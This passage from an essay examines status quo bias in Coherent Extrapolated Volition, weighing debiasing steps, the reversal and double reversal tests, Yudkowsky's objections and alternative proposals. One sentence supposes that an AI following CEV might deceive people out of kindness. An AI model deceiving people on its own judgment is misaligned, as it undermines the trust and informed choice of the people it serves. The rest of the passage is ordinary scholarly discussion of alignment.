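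Models also differ too much to support a single conclusion. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports asking each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to throw the switch in the trolley problem. GPT-4o advised throwing it 41.5 per cent of the time, and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did so 99.2 per cent of the time. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could affect models' answers. Some of the reported biases may therefore depend on the wording of the test.

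Lee and colleagues tried to correct the eight models with different prompts, with mixed results. Asking the models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it raised the average rate of double inaction from 30 to 40 per cent. Asking them to imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised it to 57 per cent. The researchers suspect that the models' first answers favoured inaction and the rest of their output justified those answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the rate to 14 per cent, but raised the rate of the opposite mistake, acting in both versions, from 6 to 14 per cent.

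Programmers could look for such biases by comparing an AI's predictions with what people actually choose. They could do this for Clara as she is today, but not for Clara after fifty more years of learning and thought, because there is no such person whose choices they could check.

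## Adding a separate debiasing step: what it would do and what it would cost

Designers who expect some status quo bias to remain after all eight clauses are applied could add a separate instruction to remove it. The instruction could take at least three forms, which differ in how much say they give the people whose volition the AI extrapolates.

The mildest debiasing step is a warning and a prompt to reflect. The AI would tell the neighbour who supports Wednesday closing that people tend to overvalue existing arrangements, ask her to recall times she had done so, and let her judge the rule again. The designers would choose which bias to mention, but she would decide whether it had affected her.

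The AI could instead test her judgements. If she opposed closing the shops on fewer afternoons, it could ask whether she wanted them closed on more. If she opposed that too, she would have to explain why the present number was right. The designers would choose the test, and someone would have to decide whether her explanation was good enough.

A fixed discount would leave nothing to her. The AI might take 2 points off everyone's rating of whatever is already in place. Suppose three residents each rate opening the shops all week at 6, but have different attitudes to existing things:

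| Resident | Her rating of Wednesday closing | Her rating without any bias | Her rating after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvalues what exists by 2 points | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Has no bias | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Undervalues what exists by 2 points | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The discount corrects the bias of the resident who overvalues what exists. But it would make the AI record the unbiased resident as preferring to open, when she prefers closing. The AI's estimate for the resident who undervalues what exists would be 4 points too low instead of 2.

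A smaller discount would do less damage. It might be enough if people can remove the rest of a bias themselves once something outside has weakened it, as they can in the numerical model of a stuck bias. Measuring each person's bias separately would not make the discount safe, because the measurement would also include the loyalty to valuable things that Cohen defends.

### Evidence on warnings and training

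In *Breaking the Status-Quo*, Bastian, Fredriks and Englis (2026) tested a combination of warning and reflection on 283 Americans. Each participant made three business decisions in which one option kept things as they were. Before deciding, one group read about status quo bias and then answered five prompts about past decisions in which they had repeated an earlier choice without properly considering the alternatives. Another group did these tasks in the opposite order. A control group spent about as long describing five sketches of everyday scenes.

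Out of three decisions, the control group kept the status quo 0.90 times on average. The average was 0.56 for people who read the warning first and 0.70 for people who reflected first. Nearly half the participants had started a business, but this made no significant difference.

The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The result is still convincing for the group that read the warning first (p = 0.001), but the result for the group that reflected first (p = 0.047) only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold and would miss it in a two-sided test. The two orders did not differ significantly, so the study gives little evidence that the warning has to come first.

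Nobody received only the warning or only the reflection prompts, so we can't tell which of them helped. The reflection prompts also described the mistake participants were supposed to look for, whereas CEV's clause "thought faster" would not direct anyone's attention to a particular bias. Participants thought about status quo bias because the experimenters had named it, so the study supports adding a debiasing step but provides little evidence about whether people would correct themselves unprompted.

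It is also unclear how close the participants came to the right answer. An unbiased person would sometimes keep the status quo because it was the best option. The main experiment had no group that saw the same decisions without a status quo, so an average of 0.56 could mean that some bias remained, or that people had started to avoid the status quo just because it was the status quo. Participants who had read about the bias could also guess what the experimenters hoped to see. The session took about 18 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

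In other cases, the effects of longer training have lasted. In 2015 the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested an instructional video and a computer game that gave players personal feedback on their mistakes. Both reduced several biases, including the bias blind spot, and much of the improvement remained two or three months later. In a 2019 follow-up, business students who had already played such a game did better in a case exercise than students who had not, even though their teachers did not tell them the two were connected. Two studies, from 2021 and 2024, found that a short explanation of why the tempting answer to a reasoning puzzle is wrong helps people solve similar puzzles.

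None of this training targeted status quo bias. A trainer can correct someone's answer to a puzzle because the puzzle has a right answer. But to give Clara feedback on her vote to keep the old wooden bridge, a trainer would first have to know whether her extra 2 points came from a bias or a value.

### The reversal test

A test avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to know the right answer in advance to find judgements that are hard to defend together. Bostrom and Ord designed the best-known one in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for a debate about using genetic engineering to raise human intelligence. Many people thought the results would be bad even if the method was medically safe, and Bostrom and Ord suspected status quo bias was part of the reason. They think removing a powerful bias can sometimes improve a judgement more than collecting further facts.

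Bostrom and Ord count only mistaken preferences as bias. In one experiment they discuss, students received either a mug or a large bar of chocolate at random, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. They don't treat this as a clear case of bias, because the students may have become fond of what they had, which need not be irrational. Their test is for judgements about what would be good, which fondness for one's own mug doesn't justify.

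Suppose people live to about eighty, and the woman who thinks a natural lifespan is the proper one says it would be worse if they lived to ninety. The AI asks whether it would be better if they lived to seventy, and she says that would be worse too. She is now committed to the view that eighty is better than the values on either side of it. LessWrong's *reversal test* page quotes Bostrom and Ord's reason for being suspicious of this. Of the many values a lifespan could have, very few can be better than the values around them, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one was. They conclude that someone in her position has to give a reason for thinking it is.

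She could argue that eighty years is best because evolution adapted the human body to it. Bostrom and Ord take this kind of argument seriously but doubt that what suited our ancestors still suits us, and natural selection favours having descendants, not having a good life. She could also say that each generation should make way for the next. That is a reason against living for a thousand years, but she would still have to explain why eighty is a better balance than ninety.

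She could also admit that ninety would be better but object to the transition. Countries would have to rearrange pensions and careers, and young people might wait longer for promotion. This objection is legitimate if the difficulties are large enough, though many of them would be temporary, while the gain in years would be lasting. Finally, she could point out the risk that longer lives would affect society in ways nobody can foresee, though some of those effects could be good.

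The size of the change matters too. If the ideal lifespan were ninety years, and lives were worse the further they fell from it in either direction, someone could sensibly prefer eighty to both forty and a hundred and fifty. She would be making a mistake only if she also preferred eighty to eighty-one. An AI that asked only about large changes would therefore suspect bias in people who had made no mistake.

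Janhonen objects to examining one quantity at a time, because the features of a society depend on one another. People choose when to study, have children and retire partly on the assumption that they will live to about eighty. If the rest of society has adjusted to that figure, it is less of a coincidence that eighty works better than seventy or ninety. But the same process could make ninety work just as well after a few generations, in which case this is another argument about the disruption caused by changing. The philosopher Clarke (2016) disagrees with the test's original account of who must prove what. He argues that people can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

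One limit is that some changes have no opposite. If the neighbour resists moving early closing from Wednesday to Thursday, the AI can't ask her about a change in the other direction, as it could ask about a shorter lifespan if she resisted a longer one.

People can also pass the test individually and still look biased as a group. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose the combination they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable one that the other group had. In the group with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose their own combination and 5.8 per cent chose the other group's. Any one customer could have a good reason for her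 choice, such as having already bought a generator. It is much less likely that the electricity company had given most people in both groups exactly what suited them. An AI that modelled everyone could notice this pattern, but it would not know which customers were mistaken.

### The double reversal test

Because people can exaggerate drawbacks and risks to defend what they already prefer, Bostrom and Ord added a second test. Their example involves a poison that damages people's brains and a therapy that compensates for the damage, but the test also applies to lifespan.

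Suppose a pollutant gets into the world's water and will shorten lives by ten years. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe treatment that permanently adds ten years. The woman would presumably accept the treatment, since it keeps lifespans at eighty. Decades later, the pollutant begins to disappear by itself. If nobody does anything, people will now live to ninety. The AI asks her whether they should put something harmful back into the water to keep lifespans at eighty.

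If she says no, she has accepted the outcome she rejected at the start, a world with clean water in which people live to ninety. Pensions and careers would need the same rearrangement, and longer lives would have the same unforeseeable effects. If she accepts the disruption and risks here, they can't be the whole reason she refused before. The difference is that keeping lifespans at eighty now requires an action.

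However, her answer may have little to do with lifespan. Most people think it is worse to poison someone than to leave them without a treatment, so she might refuse to poison the water even if she believed that ninety was too long. Bostrom and Ord set aside such moral limits on action and consider only whether the consequences would be good, but an ordinary person may not separate the limits from the consequences. The AI could make the question fairer by replacing the poison with a harmless way of switching the treatment off.

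The test also doesn't work on people with the firmest preferences. Someone attached enough to a lifespan of eighty would say the treatment should be switched off. Her answers in the two stories would then agree, and the AI would still have to work out whether she had a considered view about human life or a very strong bias.

When the answers conflict, at least one of them needs revising, but the conflict doesn't show which. Bostrom and Ord think it should usually be the original refusal. If the woman decides for herself, a high standard for change may lead her to revise the other answer instead. If the AI decides for her, its designers would have to write a rule for telling good reasons from bad ones.

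### Yudkowsky's case against tinkering

Yudkowsky argued against additions like these in 2004, though his concern was selfishness rather than status quo bias. Designers might want to rule out in advance the possibility that most people would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. He thought that tinkering with the initial dynamic would make it more complicated and more likely to contain an error, and that the designers could easily exclude something that made more sense than they realised.

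Errors would accumulate as designers added corrections. Psychologists have named dozens of biases, and designers who correct for one have no obvious reason to stop there. If they added twenty corrections, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 36 per cent. Yudkowsky was less than 95 per cent confident in his own judgement. He wrote that if he drew up a list of ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

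His more fundamental objection is that the programmers' own judgment would set the standard. He imagines an AI that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred. Someone must have used their own human judgment to decide that compassion was good and hatred was bad. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate everyone's ability to make such judgments instead of adopting the conclusion of one team of programmers. He describes programmers who write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into an AI's search for leaders as "taking over the world by proxy". If overvaluing existing things is a fault, people who knew more and thought longer should recognize it as one and want to be rid of it. If they would not, the designers would have only their own opinion to justify correcting it.

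To check whether designers are overstepping, he suggests imagining a team whose values one finds abhorrent (his example is al-Qaeda) and asking what rules one would want that team to follow. A progressive who wants the AI to discount old customs would not want a team of traditionalists to make it discount new ideas. Both sides would probably be happier with neither discount.

Yudkowsky would let the designers stop a CEV that had gone wrong, but not redirect it. He considers giving the power to stop it to a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it.

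This safeguard gives status quo bias another way to affect the outcome, because a judge with an ordinary attachment to the present might reject a good future for being strange. Yudkowsky points out that even most of the people who wanted to abolish slavery in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000, and he thinks something about a good future is bound to horrify us. He wants the judge to be unusually tolerant and broad-minded. But then the designers would be selecting someone partly for being less attached to the familiar, so they would be correcting for the bias in one person after refusing to correct for it in everyone else.

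### What the designers can't avoid deciding

Supporters of a debiasing step can reply that designers influence the outcome whatever they do. Yudkowsky agrees that their choices will make a huge difference, and writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". By choosing the clauses, designers already treat some features of people as defects, such as Fred's false belief about the diamond and his hatred of Steve. Leaving status quo bias alone is also a choice, and the bias will then affect the result.

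This reply makes some additions more acceptable than others. Almost nobody wants to act on a false belief about which box holds a diamond, but many people want to give existing things some extra weight. Yudkowsky's comparison with a hostile team helps distinguish the forms a debiasing step could take. Traditionalists and progressives could agree that the AI should describe every choice from both sides, and could accept a reversal test that worked in both directions. Under that test, someone who welcomed both an increase and a decrease would have to explain why the present value was worse than the values around it. But traditionalists would have no reason to accept a discount that counted only against existing arrangements.

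Another reply is that the step could be provisional. The initial dynamic can rewrite itself, so the extrapolated people could repeal a correction they disliked. Yudkowsky warns that additions are often harder to take out than to put in, and a debiasing step could be especially hard to take out. If it had removed people's love of old streets along with their bias, they might see no reason to restore that love.

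The AI could avoid this problem by extrapolating everyone twice, with and without the debiasing step. The step would matter only where the two results differed, and there the AI could show each version of a person what the other had concluded and why. The disagreement would end if the uncorrected version recognised her mistake or the corrected version realised what she had lost through debiasing. If neither changed her mind, the AI could leave the matter open, but in practice that would keep the existing arrangement in place.

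Running two versions would still give the designers some power if they chose between the results. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts at a workable design, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). A choice between two versions is only one bit, but he allows further attempts because the earlier ones might fail. He calls it gerrymandering to look through several workable designs for the one that suits you best, and designers would be doing this if they ran both versions and then picked the less conservative result.

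If honest CEV produced something terrible, Yudkowsky would consider intervening from outside by starting again from an idealised human being with "an initial push toward altruism". Designers could likewise keep a debiasing step in reserve. But they would need to notice the failure first, and a result full of status quo bias might look reasonable to them.

### Proposals that correct from outside

Other writers have been more willing to include a debiasing step. An early plan, *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* (Hoang, 2018), divides the work of a safe AI among several components. One of them, called Charlie in a later revision, scores how desirable each state of the world would be. Hoang has Charlie remove cognitive biases from people's intuitive preferences, so that the result is more coherent and better informed but still reflects what they really regard as preferable.

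The plan does not include a way to tell which preferences are biased. Hoang suggests that people's answers to questions may be a better guide than their behaviour, because someone who keeps watching cat videos may say she wishes she wanted to watch mathematics videos instead. Asking people works when they disapprove of what they do, but it would not have helped with the participants in the chocolate study, who sincerely attributed their ratings to taste. In the end, Hoang also relies on predicting what better versions of people would want, so the plan has much the same problem as CEV.

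Dale and Saad worry more about an AI correcting values too eagerly. An AI that accepted evolutionary arguments against some human values might learn, correctly, that people's low regard for animals grew out of loyalty to their own tribe. It might then reject other values with the same origin, including the special importance of friends and family. A debiasing step could go wrong in a similar way. An AI that learned to discount customs people like only because they are familiar might also discount people's attachments to their languages, home towns and oldest friends, since these depend partly on familiarity.

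For this reason, Dale and Saad think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little. A safe AI that accepts a bad argument of this kind could become dangerous, and accepting even a sound one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They compare humanity to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes as long as none is fatal.

One proposal is to hand decisions to a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would probably not mislead the rest. Its proponents expect most of the parliament's mistakes to be failures to act, and they want people to be able to correct these by updating the members. This is sensible protection against disaster. But if the parliament had to approve every correction for status quo bias, it would itself favour the status quo, as CEV's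 demand for broad agreement does.

Kazeev and Phan propose four fixed standards that don't depend on what people want. Competence is the AI's aim, and the other three standards limit how it may pursue that aim. Kazeev and Phan point out that CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, because an AI must get the facts right to predict what people would want if they knew more. The two approaches differ when a limit conflicts with people's wishes. If an AI following CEV concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of deceiving people out of kindness, it would deceive them, but an AI built to the four standards would not.

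Kazeev and Phan expect critics to call these standards a product of Western culture. They accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each standard depends on something other than popularity. Accuracy, for instance, is judged against reality, and competence by results. This allows the AI to contradict a majority. They cite estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and most adults in some countries, believe that a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. Even where that belief persists because parents have always hit their children, an accurate AI would have to report the evidence of harm.

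No similar benchmark exists for how much people should care about what they already have. Kazeev and Phan leave conflicts between growth and conservation to people's own values, because they think neither side is simply correct. An AI built to their standards would tell Clara truthfully how long each bridge would last and what it would cost. It would then let her choose, without correcting any bias she brought to the decision.
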